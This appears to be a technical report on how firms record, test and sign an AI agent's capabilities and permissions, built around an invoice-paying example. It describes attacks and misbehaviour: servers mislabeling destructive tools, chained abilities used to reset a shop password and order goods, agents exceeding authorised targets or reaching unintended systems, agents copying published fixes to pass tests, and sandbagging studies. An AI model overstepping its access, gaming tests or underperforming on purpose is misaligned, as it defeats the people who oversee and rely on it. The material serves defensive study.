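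For the invoice agent, a token could list the capability `example-firm:bank-transfer` and, separately, a scope for creating payments with a €500 constraint. The capability list can't include the €50,000 ceiling because each entry is only a name. The firm could state the ceiling in the capability's description, which the proposal lets other systems look up at a web address.

But all of these fields share one signature and one expiry date, so the token has the drawbacks of a combined record. Publishers list an agent's capabilities when they register it, and a login service might copy that list into the token. The bank would then see self-declared claims signed by a login service it trusts, and could easily mistake them for attested ones.

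The proposal's term "capability-based authorization" adds to the risk, because a developer could reasonably conclude that a service should accept a payment from any agent whose token lists `bank-transfer`. The agent would then have permission to pay because it is able to pay. Nagabhushanaradhya requires services to validate the delegation chain, which ought to prevent this, but the chain is an optional field, so a token can list capabilities without showing any delegated scopes.

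### Entries in a company directory

Many firms already manage staff accounts in a central directory and could add their agents to it. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a 2015 standard for copying account data between directories and applications, and drafts from 2025 would extend it to agents. SCIM's record for a person has fields for groups, roles and entitlements, and each organisation chooses its own names for roles and entitlements. The agent drafts take the same approach.

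These permission fields are loosely defined. An entitlement called "payments" might mean a login for the payment software or authority to spend money. Staff at the firm probably know which, but a program at the bank cannot determine it.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, introduced as a preview in 2025, gives agents their own identities in Entra, the directory many companies use for staff logins. An administrator can assign permissions to an agent and record who is responsible for it. Within Microsoft's own services, these permissions also limit what the agent can access, because the services reject calls from an agent that lacks them. The list may not cover everything the agent can reach, however. If the invoice agent's payment tool has its own key to the bank, the directory entry won't show the €50,000 ceiling, or even that the agent can make payments.

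Directories also work best inside one organisation. AGNTCY's identity service can create a separate Entra registration for each agent, but AGNTCY notes that this model doesn't extend to other firms. Someone would have to register each agent with each partner and exchange a secret before the agent could call that partner's agents.

### Hints about tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to find and call tools. A server can attach annotations to each tool it offers. In the 2025 revisions of the specification, these include hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating the same call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world.

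The annotations are capability claims about a tool, made by whoever runs the server. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Suppose an agent's software asks the user to confirm every call except those to tools labeled read-only. A malicious server could label a file-deleting tool as read-only, and the software would call it without asking the user.

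Accurate annotations on the payment tool would show that it makes changes and affects outsiders, but they would not include an amount. The tool's input description is a better place for the ceiling. MCP tools describe their inputs in JSON Schema, which has a keyword for the maximum value of a number, so the supplier could set the maximum payment to 50,000. Someone would still have to test whether the tool rejects €50,001, and the schema doesn't show that the agent has permission to pay €50,000.

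### "Capability" as a name for permission

Some research proposals use "capability" for what the agent may do. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a set of security protocols for agents that work across organisations. Each agent has an identity card of this form:

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

AIC stands for Agent Identity Card, and GAR for Global Agent Registry, the body that signs the card. The signature covers three items joined together: the agent's identifier (DID_agent), its public key (K_pub) and its "capability boundary" (S_max). Zou and colleagues define this boundary as the maximum set of permissions the agent may ever exercise.

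InterSAGE's "capability boundary" sets the most an agent may be permitted to do. Despite its name, it limits what the agent is able to do only where software enforces it. InterSAGE's own runtime does so, but if the payment tool belongs to a supplier that doesn't use InterSAGE, the agent can still send €50,000 when the boundary forbids it. An agent may also have fewer permissions than its boundary includes. When two agents work together, the session gets only the permissions that both of their boundaries include, and the responding agent's own policy can narrow these further.

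InterSAGE records technical ability elsewhere. Free-form tags such as `financial-analysis` help other agents search but have no effect on enforcement. More usefully, each skill or tool has a manifest with separate fields for the permissions it needs (`perms_required`) and what it enables the agent to do (`caps_provided`). The skill's distributor or the tool's provider signs the manifest, so the description comes from the party that knows the skill or tool.

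However, the tool manifest also identifies the agent as authorised to use the tool. For the invoice agent, the payment tool's supplier would sign this statement, so the bank should treat it as a software licence, not as approval for any payment. InterSAGE is also still only a design, and Zou and colleagues leave the detailed proofs, performance tests and experience of real use to later papers.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency on a person's behalf. The owner signs a certificate for each agent. The certificate lists the agent's "granted capabilities", such as payment and negotiation, and sets an expiry date and the most the agent may spend on its own in a single transaction for each asset. It also includes the hash of a longer policy, which can limit the amount per payment, the daily, weekly and monthly totals, the payees and the hours of operation.

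Every limit in the invoice agent's grant has an equivalent there, from the €500 maximum to the list of suppliers. The person who owns the money signs the certificate, which is also right for a grant. But in spite of the word "capabilities", it contains only permissions. If the bank saw a €500 limit in such a certificate, it could draw several wrong conclusions:

- **That a faulty agent could lose at most €500 per payment.** Wang's guarantee depends on the agent having no way to sign a payment except through the software that checks the policy. An agent that could get around that software could sign for any amount.
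- **That the agent will never make a larger payment.** The limit covers only what the agent may spend without asking. Requests that fail the policy check go to the owner, who can approve them.
- **That €500 is the agent's highest limit.** An agent can have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. Another policy might allow more.
- **That the agent may pay anyone up to €500.** The list of approved payees is in the policy, and the certificate contains only a hash of that policy.

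### When a skill's publisher approves its tools

In Anthropic's Agent Skills format, published as an open specification in December 2025, a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. This is a narrower sense of "skill" than the Agent Card's. Each skill has a manifest with a name, a description and some optional fields. One of these, `allowed-tools`, lists tools pre-approved for the skill. The specification described the field as experimental, with support that varied between products. A skill's publisher can therefore pre-approve tools in the manifest if the software running the agent supports the field.

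Suppose the firm downloads a skill for reading foreign invoices, and its manifest lists the payment tool under `allowed-tools`. The agent could already call that tool, but its software asked a clerk to confirm each payment. While the skill is active, the software skips that confirmation because the tool is on the publisher's list. The agent's capabilities haven't changed, but the publisher's declaration has replaced the clerk's permission without anyone in finance approving it.

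It is reasonable to treat installing the skill as the firm's consent if someone read a short list and knew what the tools did. This is much less convincing if nobody opened the file, or if a later update added the payment tool. It also depends on who installed the skill, since a clerk who can install software may have no authority to waive the confirmation of payments.

InterSAGE handles a similar list more safely by treating the `perms_required` field in a skill's manifest as only a request. The agent's trusted software confirms that the identity card permits what the skill needs. The firm could get much the same protection by ignoring `allowed-tools` in downloaded skills and having the relevant resource owner approve each tool in the firm's own settings. The `allowed-tools` field also may not list every tool a skill can use, because pre-approving some tools does not by itself block the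 others.

### Matching formats to uses

The table compares the formats with the main fields that a separated record needs.

| Format | Responsible party | Capability claims | The agent's own permissions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card, v1.0 | Provider (optional) | Free-text skills | None | None |
| OASF record, up to v1.0.0 | Name chosen by publisher | Skills from a shared list | Only through a module | Only through a module |
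| OpenID Connect for Agents, 2025 proposal | Provider and delegator | List of names | Scopes and constraints | Expiry of the token |
| SCIM agent drafts and Entra Agent ID, 2025 | Person or team at the firm | None | Roles, entitlements or assigned permissions | When an administrator removes them |
| MCP tool annotations, 2025 | None | Hints about each tool | None | None |
| Agent Skills manifest, 2025 | None | Free-text description | Pre-approved tools | None |
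| InterSAGE, 2026 proposal | Developer and operator | Skill and tool manifests | Upper bound | Expiry of the card |
| AESP, 2026 | Owner of the money | None | Spending limits, payees, hours | Expiry of the certificate |

The table leaves out known limits and test evidence because these formats hardly cover them. Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal has an attestation field, but the field mainly covers the agent's origin and integrity, so a bank couldn't use it to learn how often the agent misreads an invoice.

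For an agent that works only inside one firm, a directory entry is the practical choice for identity and permissions, because administrators already know how to manage and close accounts. The firm still needs a separate file for capabilities. An Agent Card suits an agent that outsiders have to find and contact, and OASF suits a large catalogue that people search by skill. The OpenID Connect proposal would help when an agent must show which user it is acting for, but only if both sides agree to implement it. AESP is useful mainly as a model for writing payment limits, and InterSAGE as a model for deciding who should sign which claim. MCP annotations suit warning a user about a tool, and skill manifests suit packaging instructions, but neither can serve as an agent's identity record.

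The invoice agent needs more than one of these formats. The firm could publish an Agent Card that tells suppliers where to send invoices and leaves out all amounts. The bank and the security team would receive the capability part in the firm's own layout, and the grant would stay with the payment system. The Agent Card has no field for the identifier `example-firm:invoice-agent-7`, so the firm would have to add one through an extension. Without that field, the bank could match the card to the capability part only by the agent's name and web address.

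## Finding out what the agent can do

According to the capability part of the invoice agent's record, the agent can transfer up to €50,000. The IT department has to check this before signing it, and the right check depends on what "can" means. It may mean a skill that the agent's publisher advertises, such as paying invoices. It may mean technical access, here the payment tool and key included in the deployment. Or it may mean potential, which is what the model could do with that access if someone prompted or trained it differently.

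An agent's advertised skills, technical access and potential can differ. The publisher might advertise payment in any currency, while the connected tool sends only euros. The agent might also be good at negotiating discounts by email, although nobody has advertised this or asked it to try. A functional test checks an advertised skill, an inventory of tools and credentials establishes technical access, and an evaluation designed to draw out the model's best performance explores its potential.

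### Testing an advertised skill

A functional test gives the agent tasks with known answers. For the invoice agent, an evaluator could connect a copy of the payment tool that moves no money, supply 200 old invoices and compare each attempted transfer with the payment a clerk actually made. The payment ceiling needs a separate test that doesn't involve the model, in which someone sends the tool requests for €50,000 and €50,001 and checks which it accepts.

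Checking an agent's identity does not show what it can do. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person, a simple script and an agent could all hold the same valid credential. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can pass authentication and then misrepresent its capabilities to win work.

ACAPTCHA lets a stranger test an agent. A server generates a scenario from a random seed, and the agent must visit a series of web addresses in the right order, using what it learned at each one, faster than a person could. Passing shows that the agent can act, reason and remember. Most general-purpose agents should pass, so a bank would learn nothing about how well this one reads invoices. But the bank could use the same method to generate an invoice with random details, which the agent's publisher couldn't have prepared for.

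### Listing tools and credentials

An inventory of technical access should start with the environment the agent runs in, because the agent can use whatever access that environment has. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists four things to look for: credentials stored in settings or files, rights to run commands or change files, network access, and shared data that the agent can modify. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta (2026) proposes a parts list for agents that also covers what the agent remembers, what each credential gives access to, which actions need human approval, and which other agents it can contact.

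Credentials belong on the list because they often give access to more than a tool's name suggests. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user who logs in with an older type of access token that covers code repositories gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. An inventory entry that said only "code repository connector" would not show this. Similarly, a key that the firm issued for one invoice mailbox might open every shared mailbox in the finance department, so the administrator should check the key's permissions in the mail system rather than rely on the agent's settings.

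Logs of past activity are a poor substitute for this work. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. A list compiled from those logs would have missed the other 99%.

In 2026, agents under test reached systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions an evaluation that the company built after one such incident. A network diagram shows only the connections its author intended, so the firm should also try connections from inside the agent's environment and record which ones succeed.

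### When a tool's description doesn't match its code

The quickest way to fill in the record is to copy the description that comes with each tool. A model choosing a tool also relies on this description, along with the tool's name and inputs, because it doesn't see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) measures how often the description doesn't match the code, using 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers.

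They compare what a description claims with what the code does, in two respects. Write Φ for a tool's function and Ψ for its effects on the world around it. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The first condition covers tools that do more or less than described, or something else entirely, and descriptions too vague to have a clear meaning. The second covers undisclosed effects: using a lot of computing resources, changing files or settings, and sending data elsewhere. An effect that the description discloses but the code never produces doesn't meet the second condition.

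Shi and colleagues' software finds each tool in a server's code and extracts its description, without running the tool. It then collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, the helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations such as web requests. A language model compares the description with the collected code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, the model is prompted a third time to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

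The double questioning made a large difference. The researchers checked 400 results by hand, 200 that the software had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent. Asking only about consistency caught 47.21% of the real mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97.46% of the real mismatches (its recall), and 96.00% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

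Across the collection, the software flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35.00%. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common fault, in 35.40% of the flagged cases, was claiming a function that the code doesn't have. Undisclosed effects made up 24.8%. Only 183 servers accounted for 60.30% of the flagged tools.

The recall figure is probably too high, because half of the sample consisted of tools that the software had flagged, whereas flagged tools are a small minority of the full collection. Of the 200 sampled tools that the software had passed as consistent, five were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% holds for the roughly 15,100 tools that it passed in the full collection, it missed about 380 mismatches there, and its recall was closer to 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the true number of missed mismatches could be anywhere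 from about 160 to 870. The 9.93% figure is therefore probably a little too low. It also applies only to servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers.

These error rates are substantial for a record compiled from descriptions. If an agent had ten tools and each had an independent 9.93% chance of a mismatch, the chance of at least one wrong entry would be 1 − 0.9007¹⁰, or about 65%. Because mismatches cluster on certain servers, the chance would be much lower for a firm that takes all its tools from one careful supplier and higher for one that picks a careless supplier.

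If a tool lacks a function listed in its description, the result is usually just wasted time, but a missing safeguard can be dangerous. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool whose code submitted orders immediately, even though it was described as requiring the user's approval for each one. If the invoice agent's payment tool had the same fault, the firm might record "asks before each payment" as a limit and rely on that limit when deciding to connect the tool.

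Smaller errors can also be costly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for an input. Suppose the payment tool's description asks for the amount in cents, but the code reads it as euros. To pay €320, the agent enters 32,000, and the tool sends €32,000, which is within its ceiling. Publishers also have a reason to make descriptions attractive, because when several servers did the same job, the one with a well-written description had a 72% chance of being chosen, compared with 20% by chance.

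The firm should mark any entry it copies from a description as self-declared, even if its own staff did the copying or the supplier signed the description. For a payment tool, someone should read the code as well. If a supplier hosts the tool and keeps the code private, the firm can test the tool from outside or ask the supplier to vouch for specific behaviour.

### What tools can do together

A record can have an accurate entry for every tool and still leave out something the agent can do. Suppose the firm gives the invoice agent access to the mailbox where invoices arrive, and lets it run code with an internet connection so that it can convert unusual file formats. The record then has two new entries, "read mail" and "run code online".

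The firm also buys on credit from an office-supplies web shop, through an account registered to that mailbox. The agent can use code to submit the shop's "forgotten password" form, get the reset link from the mailbox, and then use code to open the link, set a new password, log in and order goods. Neither tool is enough on its own. Neither tool's entry mentions buying anything, and the payment tool's ceiling doesn't apply because the order doesn't go through that tool.

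Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a way to find such combinations. Each rule is a pair (S, T), which means that an agent with every ability in S also gains the abilities in T. The calculation starts with the abilities A in the inventory and applies the rules until they add nothing new:

C₀ = A, and Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {T : (S, T) is a rule and S ⊆ Cᵢ}

The final set, called the closure, contains everything the agent can reach under those rules. For the invoice agent, it grows like this:

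| Step | Rule | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (taken from the inventory) | Read mail, run code online |
| 1 | Run code online | Submit web forms |
| 2 | Read mail and submit web forms | Reset the web shop password |
| 3 | Reset the web shop password | Order goods on credit |

Step 2 is the one that a tool-by-tool review misses, because it needs two abilities at once. Spera proves that two agents can likewise reach a forbidden result together that neither can reach alone. The proof is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera works for a company with a patent pending on the method. The combinations do seem to be common, since 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks involved at least one step that needed several abilities together.

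The closure depends on the rules that people write. If nobody at the firm remembers the web shop account, the calculation won't find it. It is also common for a combination to look dangerous but turn out to be harmless. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 downloadable agent skills, each of which had passed a security check. Their scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs for combinations such as reading files and sending data out. After auditing 200 of the flagged combinations by hand, they estimated that only 18.2% of all flagged combinations were real risks, which would still leave thousands of risky pairs in one collection.

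A closure is therefore best used as a list of things to test. Until someone has tested the web shop route, the record should list ordering goods as a possible ability, inferred from the agent's mail and code access. Checking permissions one tool at a time leaves a similar gap. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ChainCaps* that an agent can pass the check on every tool and still read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary to an outsider.

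### What a failed test shows

If the agent places an order in a test, it can place orders, at least some of the time and under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had bad luck, poor instructions or too little time. Test results are therefore a lower bound on what the agent can do.

A test can miss a rare ability by chance. If an agent succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36% for 50 attempts. The same agent would succeed about 20 times in 1,000 attempts.

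A pass also needs careful interpretation, because the agent may have passed in a way the evaluator didn't intend. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real software faults to repair. In early runs with internet access, the agents fetched the published repair in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Those agents could clearly find a repair online, but their passes were little evidence of whether they could write one. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off internet access.

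A refusal can also look like inability. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result doesn't show that it would be unable to go beyond its target if someone prompted it differently or retrained it.

### How much depends on the surrounding software

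A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a harness can lower a model's score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the model was the same in both cases, so the lower score did not show that the model was unable to do better.

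ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a similar gap. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored at best 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness allows models to be compared on equal terms, while the other shows how a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. The higher figure is the relevant one for a claim about potential.

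In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. But many such comparisons use a single run of each combination of model and harness, and scores can vary between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model completed 4 fewer of 15 customer-service tasks after a change of harness. Repeating another test with the same model and harness changed the score by 2 of 15.

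Liu and Han repeated their runs to separate the two effects. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about 13% of the outcomes, and so did running the same harness again. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. But with one model, one harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a different model, the same harness scored 14 points above another harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that across many benchmarks, scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses.

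Liu and Han's evidence on ordinary differences is stronger because it includes reruns. Two well-built harnesses will often give much the same result, but a harness that deprives the model of something it needs, such as a memory of its own reasoning, can hide most of its ability. Cost limits can do the same. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the amount of text a model processed per solved task varied by up to 40 times, so a test with a tight budget might fail an agent that only needed more time.

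The choice of harness also affects results outside puzzles and programming. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking conduct rules on 156 cases. One model handled 93.6% of them correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy itself. The firm should therefore test the invoice agent in its everyday harness to learn how reliably the agent pays invoices. An evaluator who wants to know the worst the agent might do should try the best harness available.

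### Models that underperform

A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that evaluations could then systematically underestimate what models can do. The paper examines a check from clinical psychology: someone who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the right answers to avoid them. Small models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers, so the check can miss them.

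Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a wider range of methods. One team of researchers trained five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team studied the models' answers, varied the prompts and measured the models' internal activity, but judged only one of the five correctly. It accused all three honest models and missed one underperformer. Once it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

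Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. Training on one correct example of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model, while better prompts did so unreliably. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been holding back. If training raises the score, a capability record should report the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one.

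These results are limited because the underperforming models shared one base model and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to hold back in this way may be easier to restore to full performance than models that hold back for their own reasons. Detectors that measure internal activity may not transfer well either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work in which they performed unevenly across models and poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

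None of this suggests that the invoice agent's model would deliberately misread invoices. But a firm that rents a model over the internet often can't train it, so it can't use the most effective method. Claims about potential should therefore come from the developer or from an evaluator the developer has allowed to train the model. Whoever makes the claim should state whether they trained the model or only prompted it.

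### A template for a capability claim

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how a claim can mislead when it is reported without its test conditions. News reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A claim in an agent's record needs enough detail to prevent such comparisons. The template below contains two invented claims about the invoice agent, one from a successful test and one from a test that found nothing.

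| Field | Paying invoices | Ordering from the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Advertised skill | Potential, from mail and code access |
| Task | 200 invoices from 2025, one attempt each | 60 attempts to order from a copy of the shop |
| Version | model-x-2026-08, software 3.2 | model-x-2026-08, software 3.2 |
| Tools and harness | Test copy of payment tool, firm's usual harness | Test mailbox, code with access to the copied shop, evaluator's harness |
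| Effort to draw out ability | None beyond the firm's standing instructions | Ten different prompts, no training |
| Tester | Outside evaluator, paid by the firm | Outside evaluator, paid by the firm |
| Date | 26 October 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| Result | 192 correct, 189 on a rerun | No orders placed |
| Uncertainty | 92.3% to 98.0% | Up to 4.9% per attempt |
| Not covered | Handwritten invoices | Other harnesses, further training |

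The range for paying invoices is a 95% confidence interval for the first run. It accounts for chance, but not for differences between the 2025 invoices and the ones that will arrive next month. For the web shop, an agent with a true success rate of 4.9% would still fail all 60 attempts about one time in twenty. The 4.9% limit applies only to the prompts and harness tested, and better ones might raise the success rate well above it.

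The result should also include what went wrong in the eight failures. An agent that stopped and asked for help in all eight is safer than one that sent €32,000 instead of €320 in even one of them, though both would score 96%.

The record should list the web shop result as "not observed in 60 attempts", never under `cannot`. The `cannot` line should contain only limits that come from the tools or the network, such as a payment tool that can't send dollars. The entry should still name the tool, because the agent might find another way to pay in dollars through the web shop.

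The completed template can go in the test report that the record's `evidence` line points to, or in a signed credential that the agent carries. The template names the model, the software and the tools, so anyone who later changes one of them can see which claims need a new test.

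## Signing the capability manifest

The test template identifies the agent's software as version 3.2, but someone could edit one of the agent's files without changing that number. The test results would then describe software that the firm no longer runs. The firm can detect such an edit if it has a signed manifest that includes a hash of each component. A manifest is a machine-readable file that lists an agent's components, tools and capability claims. With the hashes, the firm can check that the files on its server are the ones the signer listed.

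### Listing and hashing the files

The IT department first lists every file that can change what the agent does. For the invoice agent, these are the standing instructions, the program code, the harness settings, the tool descriptions and any skill folders. The department then computes each file's hash with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody has yet published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

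The manifest can simply be the capability part of the firm's record with a `files` list added. The version below leaves out several lines, and its hashes are invented and shortened:

```json
{
  "part": "capability",
  "agent": "example-firm:invoice-agent-7",
  "version": {"model": "model-x-2026-08", "software": "3.2"},
  "files": [
    {"path": "instructions.md", "sha256": "7be0..."},
    {"path": "skills/pay-invoice/SKILL.md", "sha256": "c83a..."},
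    {"path": "tools/payment-tool.json", "sha256": "19f4..."}
  ],
  "can": {"action": "transfer", "payee": "any", "max_eur_each": 50000}
}
```

The firm cannot hash some components. If it rents the model over the internet, it can record only the name the provider gives. If the supplier hosts the payment tool, the firm can hash the tool's description but not the code behind it, so the supplier could change the code and every hash would still match.

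The list also has to be complete. The software that starts the agent should not start it if there is a file that isn't on the list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a new skill instead of editing an old one.

### Putting the JSON into canonical form

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but there are many ways to write the same JSON data. Two programs might put `agent` and `version` in a different order, or one might write 50000 as 5e4. The notes in *car-a2a 0.6.0*, Common Agent Runtime's software library for A2A, give the example of Rust and Python libraries that order fields differently. Without an agreed form, a signature made with one library would fail when checked with the other.

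Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785* (2020), define such a form. It removes the spaces between items, sorts the field names, writes every number and string in one fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8. For example, it turns

`{"max_eur_each": 5.0e4, "action": "transfer"}`

into

`{"action":"transfer","max_eur_each":50000}`

The document is informational, so it isn't an official internet standard, but version 1.0 of A2A requires this form for signed Agent Cards.

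The rules sort field names but keep lists in their original order. If the IT department's software lists the same files in a different order next time, the old signature won't match, so the software should always sort the files by path.

Large numbers cause a more serious problem. The format may round whole numbers above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), so 9007199254740993 and 9007199254740992 both become the second number. If a manifest stored a bank account as a number, a signature for one account could also be valid for another. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. They also forbid repeated field names. Otherwise, one program could read the first `max_eur_each` and another the last, and they could apply different limits from the same file.

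### Signing the manifest and publishing the key

JSON Web Signature (RFC 7515, from 2015) is a standard way to sign the result. The signer writes a short header, H, which names the signing algorithm and the key. If M is the manifest without its signature field, C(M) is its canonical form, and b64 is an encoding that turns bytes into plain text characters, the signature is

σ = Sign(secret key, b64(H) ‖ "." ‖ b64(C(M)))

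where ‖ joins two pieces of text. The IT department puts the header and σ in a `signatures` field in the manifest. This arrangement is called a detached signature, because the signature doesn't include its own copy of the manifest. The standard also allows a signature to contain the encoded manifest, which would avoid the need for a canonical form. But people couldn't then read the manifest without decoding it, and the finance department needs to read the `can` entry before it approves a grant.

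The department must also publish its public key. Bernstein's documentation describes a server for coordinating agents that publishes its signed card and its public keys at separate web addresses. Anyone can then verify the card without contacting the operator. But an attacker who takes over the server can replace both the card and the keys, and the forged card will pass verification. The bank should therefore get the firm's key through a separate route, for instance when the firm registers the agent for payments.

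A header can also contain a web address for the key. A bank that fetches the key from that address learns only that the manifest matches a key chosen by the manifest's author, who may be an attacker.

### Changing one skill

To verify a manifest, the bank's software parses it and rejects it if it breaks the JSON rules. The software then sets the `signatures` field aside, finds the named key among those it trusts and checks that the algorithm is one it accepts. Finally, it rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature. The bank doesn't have the agent's files, so each time the firm's own software loads one of them, it has to hash the file and compare the hash with the list.

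Suppose the skill `pay-invoice` tells the agent to stop if the account number on an invoice differs from the one on the supplier list, and an attacker deletes that instruction. Which check catches the change depends on what else the attacker can alter.

| What the attacker changes | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| The skill file | File hash: the file no longer matches the manifest |
| The skill file and its hash in the manifest | Signature: the manifest no longer matches what the firm signed |
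| Both, with a new signature made with the attacker's key | Key: the signature doesn't come from a key the bank trusts |
| Both, with a new signature made with the firm's key | None |

When an Agent Card fails verification, an administrator may find it hard to tell an attack from a mistake in the settings. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for an open-source agent framework, lists the same error message, "No valid signature found", for an altered card, a wrong key and a forbidden algorithm. AG2's verifier also rejects unsigned cards, with a different message. If it accepted them, an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature.

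The last row of the table covers a stolen key, a dishonest administrator and a server that signs automatically. AG2 lets a server alter its card for each request and signs the new version every time, so a valid signature doesn't show that a person approved the text. AG2 recommends keeping the key outside the program that serves the card. This makes the key harder to steal, but an attacker who controls the server may still be able to request signatures.

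A signed Agent Card wouldn't reveal the change to the skill file. The card contains only the publisher's description, "Reads supplier invoices and pays them", which stays the same when the attacker deletes the line. The bank also needs the manifest and some assurance that the firm checks its files against it.

A page on the Agentic AI Foundation's website describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare writes in his guide on the same site that signing protects a card's integrity and doesn't settle identity. Ghumare's account is more precise. A signature links the card to a key, and the client still has to know whose key it is and decide whether to send that organisation any work. He cites a security firm's warning about "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send tasks. The attacker could sign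 the copy with their own key, and the signature would be valid.

### What further attestations add

A manifest's signature doesn't show what happened before the IT department hashed the files, or what the server is running now. Other kinds of attestation cover some of this.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Manifest signature and file hashes | Who published this list, and are the files unaltered? |
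| Model signature | Who published this model, and are its files unaltered? |
| Build provenance | What source and process produced this program? |
| Hardware attestation | Is this the software the server is running? |

**Model signing** applies the same procedure to a model's files, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A firm that downloads its model can then detect a damaged or substituted copy. If somebody trains the model further, the files change and need a new signature. A firm that rents its model gets no files to check, so it has to trust the provider to run the right model.

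**Build provenance** is a record of how a program was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for such records. In version 1.0, released in April 2023, the first build level requires only that a record exist. At the second level, a hosted build service must sign the record. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep its signing key away from the scripts it runs. A related project, in-toto, provides a format for attaching a statement to a file identified by its hash. In-toto also lets a project's owner sign a plan of the expected steps and who may perform each, so that a checker can detect skipped steps.

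If an attacker replaces the invoice agent's program after the build but before the IT department hashes it, the manifest will contain the replacement's hash, and all the checks in the previous part of this procedure will pass. But the build service's record contains the original hash, so comparing the two reveals the swap. Provenance is less useful for the `pay-invoice` skill because it is a text file that needs no build, and the firm can compare it directly with the copy its staff reviewed.

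**Hardware attestation** concerns the software on a running server. As the server starts, a security chip or the processor hashes each program the server loads. It then signs the hashes with a key protected by the hardware. The signed message also includes a random number from the party asking, so the firm can't reuse an old one.

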